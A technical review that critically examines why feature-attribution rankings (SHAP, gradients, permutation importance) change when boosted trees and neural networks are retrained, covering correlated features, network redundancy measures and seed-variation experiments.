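The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it applies to any attribution method, and to scores for a single input as well as averages. It also doesn't account for how far apart the scores are. Two models whose scores for a pair of features are (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) satisfy the assumption just as well as two whose scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

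### When the assumption holds

The Rashomon property can hold when two features are interchangeable. Suppose that swapping columns j and k leaves the joint distribution of the features and the target unchanged. For any model f that scores the two features differently, let f′ be the model that swaps the two inputs before applying f. Then f′ has the same expected loss as f, but the two scores are swapped. This argument applies to every model class that contains the swapped version of each of its members. Neural networks of a given architecture form such a class, because swapping the incoming weights of two inputs gives another network of the same architecture.

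This argument does not depend on the correlation. It also applies to two independent features with equal effects, where a small random difference decides which one ranks first. Correlation makes that difference larger, because shifting credit between the features then reduces accuracy only slightly.

Although f′ exists, training may not find it. Under a further theorem, training produces each order with probability one half, provided that the training procedure treats all columns alike and the scores never tie exactly. The argument for the last condition is only informal. Treating columns alike means that j ranks above k on one dataset as often as k ranks above j on the same dataset with the two columns exchanged. The two orders are therefore equally likely only on average over possible datasets. When repeated runs use the same data, small accidental differences between the columns can cause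 the same feature to rank higher every time.

XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees (models built from a long sequence of small decision trees), is an extreme case. If every tree is trained on all the rows and columns, the seed has no effect, and Caraker and colleagues got identical rankings from 50 runs. The probability of one half applies to retraining on fresh data from the same source.

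Exact symmetry is also rare. If the difference between two features' scores varies over runs roughly like a normal distribution, the share of runs that reverse the average order is

flip rate = Φ(−SNR)

where SNR is the pairwise signal-to-noise ratio and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This gives 50% for an SNR of 0, 16% for 1 and 2% for 2. Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, it predicted 22.7% and they observed 22.9%. Below 0.5 it predicted 40% and they observed only 18%. Some of the agreement is automatic, since the ratio and the flip rate come from the same models.

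Two features therefore swap ranks often only if they are similarly important as well as correlated. In a breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which describe the largest cell nuclei in each sample, have a correlation of 0.98 and swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and they swapped in only 2%. The paper's simulations are inconsistent about how large the difference in importance has to be. With ρ = 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in another.

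The theorem can also apply to conditional Shapley values, even though they hardly change between models that agree on the data. If features j and k have equal effects and symmetric causal roles, the exchanged model f′ reverses their conditional scores as well. But the scores must be close. Since f′ gives j the score that f gives k, the earlier bound implies that the two scores within f differ by at most 2ε when the outputs of f and f′ differ by at most ε on the data. Caraker and colleagues tried to test this case but used the interventional mode of the SHAP software, which they acknowledge doesn't compute exact conditional values.

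They also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable correlated pair in 68% of the datasets. They call this a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is near their 10% threshold. But the survey can also overcount unstable datasets. By their own calculation, a pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs counts as unstable if even one of them crosses it by chance.

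### The formula for boosted trees

The theorem says nothing about how unequal the credit is within one model. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a formula. Each tree in the sequence fits the residuals, the part of the target that earlier trees left unexplained. Suppose that the first tree splits on x₁, which they call the first mover. The part of x₂ that x₁ can't predict has variance 1 − ρ². They assume that later splits divide between the features in the ratio 1 to 1 − ρ², so over T trees the counts are

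x₁: T / (2 − ρ²)  x₂: (1 − ρ²)T / (2 − ρ²)

If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the attribution ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. Measured ratios of split counts rise far more slowly. They are above the formula at ρ = 0.3 but far below it at ρ = 0.9 and 0.95:

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
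| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The corrected formula is 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that a tree captures. For a single split on a normally distributed feature, the theoretical value of α is 2/π, about 0.64, and the best fit is 0.60. With the fitted value, the ratio can't exceed 2.5 even at ρ = 1, so it no longer diverges. At depth 10, the ratio is already 2.23 when ρ is 0.3, so strong correlation can't be the main cause there.

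Caraker and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify that their theorems follow from their assumptions. These assumptions include the split counts, which the table shows real trees don't match closely. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on the assumed split counts.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) provides better evidence for the mechanism itself. In its simulations, a group of five equally important features had correlations of 0.9. As a single model gained trees, the top-ranked feature's share of the group's importance kept rising. The share stayed flat when the same number of trees was spread over independently trained models and their scores were averaged. Making a boosted model larger can also make its feature rankings less reproducible. A single model with about 15,000 trees had a stability score of 0.938, compared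 with 0.958 for an ordinary one.

This mechanism depends on fitting trees one after another. In a random forest, each tree trains independently, so Caraker and colleagues expect the ratio to approach 1 as the number of trees grows. For the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, they claim the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation, because the lasso keeps one feature per group and drops the rest. This claim is too strong, because if two features have equal effects and a correlation below 1, the lasso's expected loss has a single minimum, which by symmetry gives both the same weight. In a finite sample, the lasso may drop one of them, but not necessarily.

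They give no formula for neural networks, but they argue that random initial weights break the symmetry between features. This fits the linear model discussed above, where the difference between two weights keeps its initial value. The size of the imbalance in a deep network has to be measured.

### Networks and boosted trees on the same data

Caraker and colleagues compared neural networks with XGBoost models on the breast cancer data, which has 569 samples and 30 features, giving 435 feature pairs. They counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate was above 10%. Across 20 neural networks, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) across 50 XGBoost models.

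Highly correlated pairs don't seem to explain the gap. Worst perimeter and worst area swapped ranks slightly less often in the networks, at 40% against 48%. Grouping the features by correlation puts both features in the same group for only 301 pairs, or 69% of all pairs. So at least 79 of the networks' 380 unstable pairs join features from different groups, and correlation within groups can't account for those.

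Part of the instability might be noise from the explainer. For the networks, the authors used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling and works with any model. To measure its noise, they ran it 20 times on one fixed network with different background samples.

| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 rows, one network | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
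| Background sample of 200 rows, one network | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| 20 separately trained networks | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

Changing the network made about eight times as many pairs unstable as changing the 50-row background did. Sampling noise alone never made worst perimeter and worst area change places. This is good evidence that explainer noise isn't the main source of the instability, although the noise could differ in another network.

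A more serious confound in the comparison is that each seed also chose a new split of the data into training and test sets, so both the training rows and the rows used for explanations differed between models. In a control for XGBoost, the authors trained 50 models on the same data and explained them on the same test set. The number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102, or from 37% to 23%.

They conclude that randomness in the model accounts for about 63% of the instability and changes in the test set for the rest. But the control fixed the training data as well as the test set, so it can't separate their effects. The size of the effect also depends on the setup. In another XGBoost experiment, changing only the seed made 67 pairs unstable, and changing only the training rows made 45 unstable.

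The authors report no such control for the networks. The 87% figure and the 8 to 1 ratio therefore both mix run-to-run instability with the effect of new data. If networks behave like XGBoost here, the figure for run-to-run instability alone is lower, but the experiment does not show by how much.

### Why the networks' figure is higher

Caraker and colleagues suggest three reasons for the higher figure: networks have larger Rashomon sets because they have more parameters, KernelSHAP is noisier than the exact method available for trees, and networks spread the signal more widely over their hidden units.

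KernelSHAP noise is the only explanation that has been tested directly, and it is too small to be a main cause. Noise alone made 11% of pairs unstable, while the gap between the model classes is 50 percentage points. The noise may still have pushed some borderline pairs over the threshold.

The size of neither Rashomon set was measured. Parameter count is a poor substitute because splitting a hidden unit adds parameters without adding any new function. A proper test would vary network size while keeping the data and attribution method the same.

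The comparison also didn't measure how the signal is spread over hidden units. KernelSHAP uses only a model's outputs, so a diffuse representation could affect its attributions only by changing which function training finds. The comparison provides no evidence on whether this happens.

The choice of attribution method may matter more than any of these. Caraker and colleagues also ranked features in their XGBoost models by permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's column reduces the model's performance. With this method, 91% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 41% for Shapley values in the same test. Changing the method for one kind of model thus produced a gap as large as the one between XGBoost and networks. The experiment shows that networks can give very unstable rankings on these data, but not that they are inherently less stable than boosted trees.

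### Should duplicates get the same treatment?

One response is to require attribution methods to handle duplicated features consistently. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* offers the example of a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, which shouldn't change which factor seems important. It models a near-duplicate as

xⱼ = αxᵢ + √(1 − α²) · Z

where Z is independent noise. As α approaches 1, xⱼ becomes a copy of xᵢ. The proposed criterion, **redundancy-collapse consistency**, compares two lists of scores. The first comes from explaining the full input and deleting the score of xⱼ. The second comes from merging the two features into one and explaining the shorter input. The lists should become identical as α approaches 1. A reliability score, 1/(1 + Δ), summarises the result, where Δ is the average distance between the lists.

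A method that splits the score evenly between two equal features fails the criterion, even though the paper's appendix describes a good method as one that gives redundant features almost equal scores. If the two scores are a and 1 − a, deleting the second leaves a, while a single merged feature would get 1. The criterion is therefore met only when a = 1.

The MCIR method scores a feature by the information it adds beyond its most correlated neighbours, so a near-duplicate's score falls towards zero. If two duplicates each count as the other's neighbour, both scores fall towards zero, however important their shared information is.

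The paper's convergence theorem doesn't help choose a method, because it assumes the method already satisfies the criterion. A method that returns the same scores for every input gets the highest possible reliability score, so the authors accept that reliability alone doesn't make an explanation useful. They also test redundancy without retraining the models, so the reliability score doesn't measure run-to-run instability.

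Even a consistent version of the criterion can hide which feature a model uses. Suppose a plant has two temperature sensors that normally agree, and its model uses only the first. If the first sensor breaks, the predictions go wrong, while a fault in the second has no effect. Operators could not tell this from an attribution that credits both sensors equally. Averaging attributions over retrained models has the same drawback, since some of those models may use the second sensor.

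Caraker and colleagues distinguish between explaining what one model learned and what models of its kind learn. They calculate that reporting m interchangeable features as tied discards log₂(m!) bits of information about a single model's ranking, or 6.9 bits for five features. They consider this information unreliable because retraining would change it. But it still describes that model, which matters to someone debugging it after deployment. They recommend showing the single model's scores alongside the averaged ones, with a warning about instability.

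They also recommend reporting one total for each correlated group. For the family a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂, the total is 1 whatever the value of a, so retraining doesn't change it. But the plant's operators would need the separate scores to know which sensor to maintain.

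## How redundancy differs from capacity

Caraker and colleagues suggested that neural networks' attribution rankings are unstable partly because networks have many parameters and partly because they spread information over many hidden units. The number of parameters is a matter of capacity and is fixed before training, while the spread of information is a matter of redundancy and depends on the learned weights.

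Redundancy can change while capacity stays fixed. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained a network with one input feature and 200 hidden ReLU units on four examples. After 447 epochs (passes through the data), the network fitted the examples, and its units' incoming weights pointed in widely scattered directions. Training continued with weight decay, and by epoch 80,000 the units that still responded to the data formed a few tight groups. Units in a group had proportional incoming weights and biases. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c, each group acted as a single unit, and the network behaved like a much smaller one. With the same large starting weights but no weight decay, the units' incoming weights stayed scattered.

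Units in the same layer can converge during training, a process called condensation. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) explains that all units in a layer obey the same equation of motion and differ only in where they start. If that equation has fewer stable points than the layer has units, many units will end up at the same points.

Splitting a unit by hand leaves the network's function unchanged, but condensation can occur alongside a change in the function. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, both the internal arrangement and the learned function changed across the four examples, and the function moved closer to the target.

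### Copies and unused units

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of unit that a network could do without. Removing a *prunable* unit barely changes the network's outputs on the data. A *redundant* unit's activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer, so adjusting those units' outgoing weights can compensate for its removal.

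They prove by construction that either kind can occur without the other. Let u be the activities in the last hidden layer of a narrow network and θ the outgoing weights, so that the output is θ·u. Each of these layers is twice as wide and gives the same output:

| Units in the wide layer | Outgoing weights | Redundant units | Prunable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and a copy of u | θ and 0 | half | half |
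| u and unrelated activities | θ and 0 | none | half |
| u and a copy of u | (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2, with b large | half | none |

Suppose that θ = 2 for some unit and b = 100. In the last row, the unit's two copies have weights 51 and −49, which sum to 2. Removing one copy changes the contribution from 2u to 51u or −49u, so neither copy can be removed without adjusting the other.

A wide network can also compute a simple function without either kind of unit. Casper and colleagues describe data in which the first feature always equals the parity of the others (1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise), and the label equals that first feature. With three other features, a layer of eight hidden units can use one unit to copy the first feature, leaving seven spare. Or it can use one unit for each of the eight patterns of the other three features, which makes every unit necessary. The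 two networks have the same capacity and the same labels, but very different redundancy. Their attributions are also very different, because the first network depends only on the first feature and the second ignores it.

### Where extra width goes

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard width to find out what real networks do with extra units. They measured prunability by removing random sets of units and estimating how many they could remove before 20% of the test labels changed. They measured redundancy with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activities vary most. If 60 directions account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 100 units, 40 units count as redundant.

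They then calculated how much the number of each kind grew, on average, when the width doubled. In an untrained network it should double too. In the trained networks it more than doubled, except for redundancy in one large ImageNet classifier and prunability in a network trained on random labels.

The number of remaining units also increased, but it less than doubled. These units can still account for most of the added width, so the growth rate alone doesn't show where most of it went. Suppose a layer has 10 spare units and 90 necessary ones, and doubling its width gives 30 spare and 170 necessary. The spare units have tripled, but 80 of the 100 new units are necessary.

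The way the initial weights were drawn also mattered. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets, a type of image classifier, that differed only in width and in the variance of their initial weights. Under one initialization scheme, wider networks became much more resistant to the removal of random units, while the correlations between their units rose only slightly. Under another, the correlations rose a lot and the resistance rose much less. The wider networks remained accurate under both schemes. Two networks of the same size and similar accuracy can therefore have different kinds of spare units.

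The numbers of prunable and redundant units grew faster than network width even in small networks trained on uncorrelated features, so correlated inputs weren't necessary for this growth. Redundancy also isn't a sign that a network has learned something general, because the number of redundant units more than doubled even in networks that had memorised random labels.

### Copies that differ by noise

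Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied redundancy in trained classifiers in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer, turned off the rest, and tested each network without retraining it.

One of the networks had 512 units in that layer and classified small photographs into ten classes. A random subset of about 100 units was enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. Linear regression on such a subset could also reconstruct the activities of the whole layer almost perfectly, with small errors that looked like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone, and by these figures the layer contains about five of them.

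Above the critical size of about 100 units, adding units reduced the test error towards that of an ensemble of 20 networks. The gap between the two errors shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units, as the error of an average does when independent measurements are added. Doimo and colleagues conclude that extra width first adds new features and later adds copies of existing ones, which the network in effect averages.

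Whether clones appear depends on the training and the task:

- The same architecture trained on the same images without weight decay had no clones.
- A network with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer had none when trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. It still misclassified about 8% of its training images, which suggests that the layer was too narrow to hold all the relevant features more than once.
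- In the ten-class network, the clones were complete only about 20 epochs after the whole network had reached zero training error.

Casper and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight decay had only a modest effect on the growth of prunable and redundant units. The two results may be compatible. Casper and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance, whereas a clone must also fit the training data and leave only uncorrelated errors. They also stopped training their AlexNets when validation performance peaked, which may have been too early for clones to form.

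Networks appear more redundant under a weaker test that measures only task accuracy after units are removed. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites work by Nanda and colleagues in which discarding random units from the intermediate layers of pretrained networks hardly reduced accuracy on downstream tasks. This shows that the remaining units carry enough information for those tasks, but not that they reproduce the whole layer. A claim that a network is "highly redundant" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the test used.

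### Information about the label

Correlation is the simplest measure of redundancy, but it compares only two units at a time. If one unit is the sum of two independent units with equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.71, although the two together determine it completely. Principal component analysis would detect this dependence, but like correlation, it counts all variation equally, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

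Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, use measures that take the task into account. They are based on mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Here Y is the label and X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) are the activities of a layer's n units. The **average degree of redundancy** is

r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y)

and measures how many units, on average, can each supply a piece of information about the label alone. The **average degree of vulnerability** is

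v̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other units) / I(X; Y)

and measures how many units, on average, a piece of information can't do without. Both range from 0 to n.

Four layers with three units each illustrate the difference. In the first three layers, Y is a random bit. In the last layer, Y and a are independent random digits from 0 to 2, and sums are taken modulo 3.

| The three units | Correlation between units | r̄ | v̄ |
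|---|---|---|---|
| Each equals Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Random bits whose parity is Y | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One equals Y, the others are unrelated to it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, a + Y and a + 2Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, no single unit carries any information about Y, but any two determine it, so losing one unit loses no information about Y. Correlation has the same value for this robust layer as for the parity layer, where losing any unit destroys all the information.

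The averages can also hide differences within a layer. Gutknecht and colleagues describe four units and a two-bit label. The first bit is the parity of the first two units, and the other two units each equal the second bit. The first pair is as fragile as possible and the second is fully duplicated, but both averages are 1 for the whole layer, as in the third row of the table.

### Redundancy during training and across layers

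Gutknecht and colleagues applied both measures to a network that recognises handwritten digits. It had five hidden layers, three with five units each so that values could be compared across layers. The network rounded every activity to one of eight levels, since mutual information isn't meaningful for continuous, noiseless activities. The researchers trained it ten times from different initial weights, for 10,000 epochs each time, and its test accuracy averaged 95.5%.

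Redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first epoch. It then settled at a lower level in the earliest layer, but dipped and rose again in the two later ones. By the end, the earliest layer was the least redundant in all ten runs, but the order of the other two varied between runs. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and every run. The general pattern was therefore reproducible, although the seed affected some details.

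A layer's vulnerability can change without a change in the network's size. In further networks, dropout silenced one randomly chosen unit of a given layer on each forward pass during training. This reduced that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left accuracy essentially unchanged. The average degree of redundancy increased only moderately, and only in the earliest layer. Whether dropout made these networks "more redundant" therefore depends on the measure used.

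A unit's vulnerability also helped to predict how much accuracy the network lost without it. When Gutknecht and colleagues silenced single units in the standard networks, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8% to 16.9%, depending on the layer. The rank correlation between a unit's vulnerability and the loss from silencing it was 0.72. In the layers trained with dropout, the average loss was below 0.3%.

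The match isn't perfect, because v̄ measures whether the information is still present somewhere in the layer, not whether the rest of the network can use it. Later layers keep the same weights when a unit is silenced, and those weights may not draw on the other units that hold the information. When two units can each do the same job, silencing either one alone may do little harm, which makes both look unimportant. Removing many units at once would reveal this, but random removal gives only an average, and finding the largest set of units that a network can lose without harm is computationally intractable.

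The study also includes an experiment with autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. They were trained on photographs of faces, with between 12 and 20 units in the narrow layer. Wider layers had higher redundancy and lower vulnerability. But the wider networks also reconstructed the faces better, and r̄ can rise higher in a wider layer because its upper limit is the number of units. The comparison does not separate redundancy from these other effects of capacity.

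### What measurements on the data miss

All these measures use a network's behaviour on the data, whereas attributions also depend on its behaviour elsewhere.

Take two features that are always equal and never negative, and compare two hidden layers. One contains two exact copies of the unit ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2). The other contains the units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). All four units have the same activity on every data point, so correlation, principal component analysis, r̄ and v̄ can't distinguish the layers. But suppose the outgoing weights are a and 1 − a, and consider the input gradient at (1, 1):

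- With the exact copies, each unit's gradient is (1/2, 1/2), so the network's gradient is (1/2, 1/2) for every a.
- With the other pair, the units' gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network's gradient is (a, 1 − a).

The copies are exactly equivalent, while the other two units are only on-data equivalent.

Unused units can also affect attributions. On the same data, the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.1) always outputs 0, so removing it changes no prediction and it would pass any test of prunability. At (1, 0), however, it outputs 0.9. If its outgoing weight is v, it raises the interventional Shapley value of x₁ at (1, 1), measured from (0, 0), by 0.45v and lowers that of x₂ by the same amount. Input gradients and integrated gradients don't change, because the unit is inactive along the whole path between the two points.

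Without weight decay, a unit that gets no training signal keeps the random weights that the seed gave it. Xu and colleagues show that under weight decay the unit's contribution shrinks exponentially. A unit with no effect on accuracy could therefore add to run-to-run instability, and weight decay would reduce that effect without making the network more redundant.

### An illustrative calculation

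The effect of redundancy on instability depends on how the pathways vary from run to run. The following calculation illustrates this but does not measure real networks.

Suppose that a feature affects the output through several pathways. Pathway i has gradient gᵢ and weight wᵢ, and the network's gradient is the weighted sum Σ wᵢgᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and are the same in every run. Over runs, every gᵢ has the same mean and the same variance s², and any two have correlation r. The variance of the sum is

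s²·Σ wᵢ² + r·s²·Σ wᵢwⱼ (the last sum is over all i ≠ j)

Because the weights add up to 1, that last sum equals 1 − Σ wᵢ². The total variance is therefore

s²·[r + (1 − r)·Σ wᵢ²]

With 16 equally weighted pathways, Σ wᵢ² = 16 · (1/16)² = 1/16. The table assumes s² = 1. For the flip rate, gᵢ is the difference between two features' gradients, assumed to be normally distributed with mean 1, so the formula Φ(−SNR) applies.

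| How the network uses the 16 pathways | Variance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All together, r = 0 | 0.0625 | below 0.01% |
| All together, r = 0.2 | 0.25 | 2% |
| All together, r = 1 | 1 | 16% |
| A single pathway in each run | 1 | 16% |

Redundancy makes attributions steadier when a network uses distinct pathways together, because their deviations partly cancel. It has no effect when the pathways are copies, which all deviate in the same way, or when each run uses only one of the available pathways.

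Even a small correlation limits the benefit. With r = 0.2, the variance can't fall below 0.2 however many pathways there are, and 16 pathways already bring it down to 0.25. Unequal weights also limit the benefit. If one pathway has a weight of 0.85 and the other 15 have 0.01 each, the variance at r = 0 is about 0.72, not much lower than with a single pathway.

Redundancy can increase the variance when near-copies have large weights of opposite sign, as in the construction by Casper and colleagues. If two pathways have weights 3 and −2, Σ wᵢ² is 13. The variance is still 1 if r = 1, but it rises to 0.9 + 0.1 · 13 = 2.2 if r = 0.9.

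The assumption that every pathway has the same mean gradient matters most in the last row of the table. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal features, and half the runs use only x₁ while the other half use only x₂. The gradient for x₁ is then 1 in half the runs and 0 in the others, which gives a variance of 0.25 even if nothing else varies. A network that always used both equally would have a gradient of 1/2 every time. The same problem arises, though less severely, if every run uses both pathways but the weights change between runs.

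None of the redundancy measures measures r. The correlation between two units describes how their activities vary together over many inputs in one network, whereas r describes how two pathways' gradients vary together over many networks at one input. Doimo and colleagues found that the noise between clones is independent, which is encouraging, but they found this for activities, not gradients. The clones in a network also share all its earlier layers, so a change the seed causes there can affect all of them in the same way, which would raise r.

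### Measuring redundancy and instability together

No published study appears to have measured both how redundant networks are and how much their attributions vary when they are retrained, though a few come close. Watson and colleagues compared attributions between runs, and also compared the same layer in different runs using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for matching linear combinations in two sets of variables. The final layers were very similar and a middle layer was much less so. But two networks can have similar layers whether or not either is redundant. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* varied layer size and measured how SHAP rankings changed between runs, so it compared networks by capacity rather than redundancy.

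Buono, Sheikholharam Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* that redundancy makes explanations less stable because, when the input changes slightly, a network can switch to another pathway and keep its output the same. This resembles the case in which each run uses a single pathway, but it concerns changes to the input of one trained network. Retraining may or may not have the same effect.

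An experiment could train, say, 50 networks in each of several conditions, using the same architecture and data and changing only the seed within a condition. One condition might use the single-unit dropout of Gutknecht and colleagues, which changes vulnerability without affecting accuracy. The attribution settings and the explainer seed would stay the same throughout. For each condition, the researchers would measure the networks' redundancy and the variance of their attributions and predictions across runs.

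Lower variance under dropout or weight decay would not be enough to show that redundancy was responsible, because weight decay also steadies the attributions of the linear model with two equal features, which has no hidden units. Comparing parts of the same trained networks would avoid this problem. Researchers could divide the last hidden layer of the 512-unit classifier into five separate clones of about 100 units, each with its outgoing weights scaled up to replace the full layer. Since a logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activities plus a constant, its input gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the units' attributions. Researchers could therefore compute attributions for each clone and for all five together. The full layer's variance over runs should be about a fifth of a single clone's if the clones' attributions vary independently, and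 equal to it if they all vary in the same way.

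## Retraining experiments with the architecture held fixed

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but researchers have often measured the size of the instability on its own by training one architecture repeatedly and comparing the attributions. Changing one random choice at a time can also show which choice causes most of the instability.

### Chest X-rays and handwritten digits

Watson and colleagues presented an early study of this kind at a computer vision conference in 2022. They used 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (a build-up of fluid), of which 47% were positive. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier, DenseNet-121, several times with different seeds. The resulting networks classified about 76% of images correctly.

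Their consistency score depends on how well a classifier, here a logistic regression, can tell two networks' attribution maps apart. The score is 0 if the classifier is always right and 1 if it does no better than chance. An architecture's score is the average over all pairs of its networks.

For SHAP, the chest X-ray networks had a consistency of 0.33, meaning the logistic regression assigned about 83% of the maps to the right network. The last column of the table gives the corresponding percentages for the other results.

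| Model | Images | Attribution | Consistency | Maps matched to the right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 83% |
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | integrated gradients | 0.17 | 92% |
| Three DenseNet-121s voting | chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 | 83% |
| Convolutional network | digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
| ResNet-18 | digits | SHAP | 0 | 100% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | digits | SHAP | 0.22 | 89% |
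| Support vector machine | digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 53% |

The study's abstract compares the 33% for networks with 94% for kernel methods, which make predictions for a new input based on its similarity to training examples. But the 94% comes from a support vector machine (SVM) trained on handwritten digits, not X-rays. Networks trained on the same digits scored between 0 and 0.22, so the gap on the same data is larger than the one in the abstract.

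The SVM's attributions were more consistent than the networks' because training an SVM means minimising a convex function, so every seed leads to nearly the same model. This consistency doesn't mean that the SVM relies on better features, and it was slightly less accurate than the networks. Its attributions hardly changed between runs even though neighbouring pixels in the digits are strongly correlated, so correlated inputs alone don't cause run-to-run instability. Instability also requires a training procedure in which the seed affects which function the model learns.

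Watson and colleagues conclude that networks are sensitive to every kind of change in training. For one digit classifier, consistency was 0.05 when only the order of the training data changed, 0.06 when the seed changed and 0.09 when the dropout rate changed. All three values are so close to zero that large differences between the causes could go undetected. Even a small systematic offset is enough to make two sets of maps fully separable.

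Explainer noise probably isn't the main reason for the low scores. Integrated gradients doesn't sample a background, yet it was even less consistent than SHAP on the X-rays.

The researchers also tested whether ordinary quality checks reveal this inconsistency. They used infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the input changes, and sensitivity, which measures how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Infidelity had a correlation of only 0.4 with consistency, and sensitivity only −0.3. This is unsurprising, since both are calculated for one network at a time, and attributions can describe each network accurately even if the networks differ.

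### Changing one random choice at a time

Apicella and colleagues provide much better evidence on which random choices matter. They trained networks in pools of 100. Within each pool, they varied only the initial weights, only the batch order, only the dropout masks, or all three, as in ordinary training. They repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes, training 8,000 networks in 80 pools.

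Three of the datasets were tables: spoken letters described by 617 acoustic features, handwritten digits described by 64 pixel values, and simulated waveforms with 21 features. The model for these was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers of 256 units, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The other two datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The model for these was ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network.

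They computed input gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which covers part of the input and measures how the output changes. They then compared pairs of networks by the share of top features they had in common, counting the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25%. They left out the less accurate networks and the inputs that a pair classified differently.

On the tabular datasets, overlap was usually lowest between networks with different initial weights. Networks that differed only in batch order or dropout masks agreed more. Overlap was also low when all three varied. This pattern held for all four attribution methods and all four cut-offs, although conditions with similar scores occasionally changed order. For input gradients and integrated gradients, this means the networks learned different functions, not just different internal arrangements.

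The linear model with two equal features suggests why initial weights might matter more than batch order. Training preserves the initial difference between its two weights whatever the order of the batches, so only different initial weights can change the ranking. This explanation fits the tabular results, but Apicella and colleagues didn't test it. They could have done so by, for example, checking whether the effect was stronger for correlated features.

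For a given dataset and batch size, every network in the batch-order and dropout pools started from the same initial weights. Batch order might matter more from a different starting point.

### The size of the Rashomon set

Apicella and colleagues found no tendency for attributions to vary more when there were more good models. On the tabular data, changing the initial weights usually produced the smallest empirical Rashomon sets but the lowest overlap between attributions. Changing the batch order usually produced the largest sets, and those networks agreed more. On the image data, widening the tolerance added many networks to the set but hardly changed their average overlap.

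The set sizes partly reflect how much accuracy varied between networks, regardless of their attributions. In the spoken-letter data with batches of 32, mean accuracy was about 86% whether the initial weights or the dropout masks varied, but the standard deviation was 1.6 percentage points with different initial weights and 0.9 with different dropout masks. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 networks is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A tolerance of 3 percentage points would then include about 26 of the networks with different initial weights and about 79 of those with different dropout masks.

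This finding weakens one of Caraker and colleagues' explanations for the networks' unstable rankings, that networks have larger Rashomon sets than boosted trees. A larger set gives attributions more room to vary only if its members differ in the relevant way. However, the finding covers only the models that ordinary training reaches, and the full Rashomon set could behave differently.

Predictions followed a similar pattern to attributions. On the tabular data, varying the initial weights also produced the most inputs on which at least two networks predicted different classes. These networks probably also differed more in their scores on inputs where they agreed about the class, which could explain some of the difference in attributions. A stricter test would compare attributions only on inputs where the networks' scores closely match.

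### Why the gap is smaller on images

On the two image datasets, it made much less difference which random choice varied. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic visual features from any starting point. They acknowledge that their experiment can't establish this. They used MLPs for all the tabular datasets and ResNet-20 for all the image datasets, so either the architecture or the type of data could be responsible.

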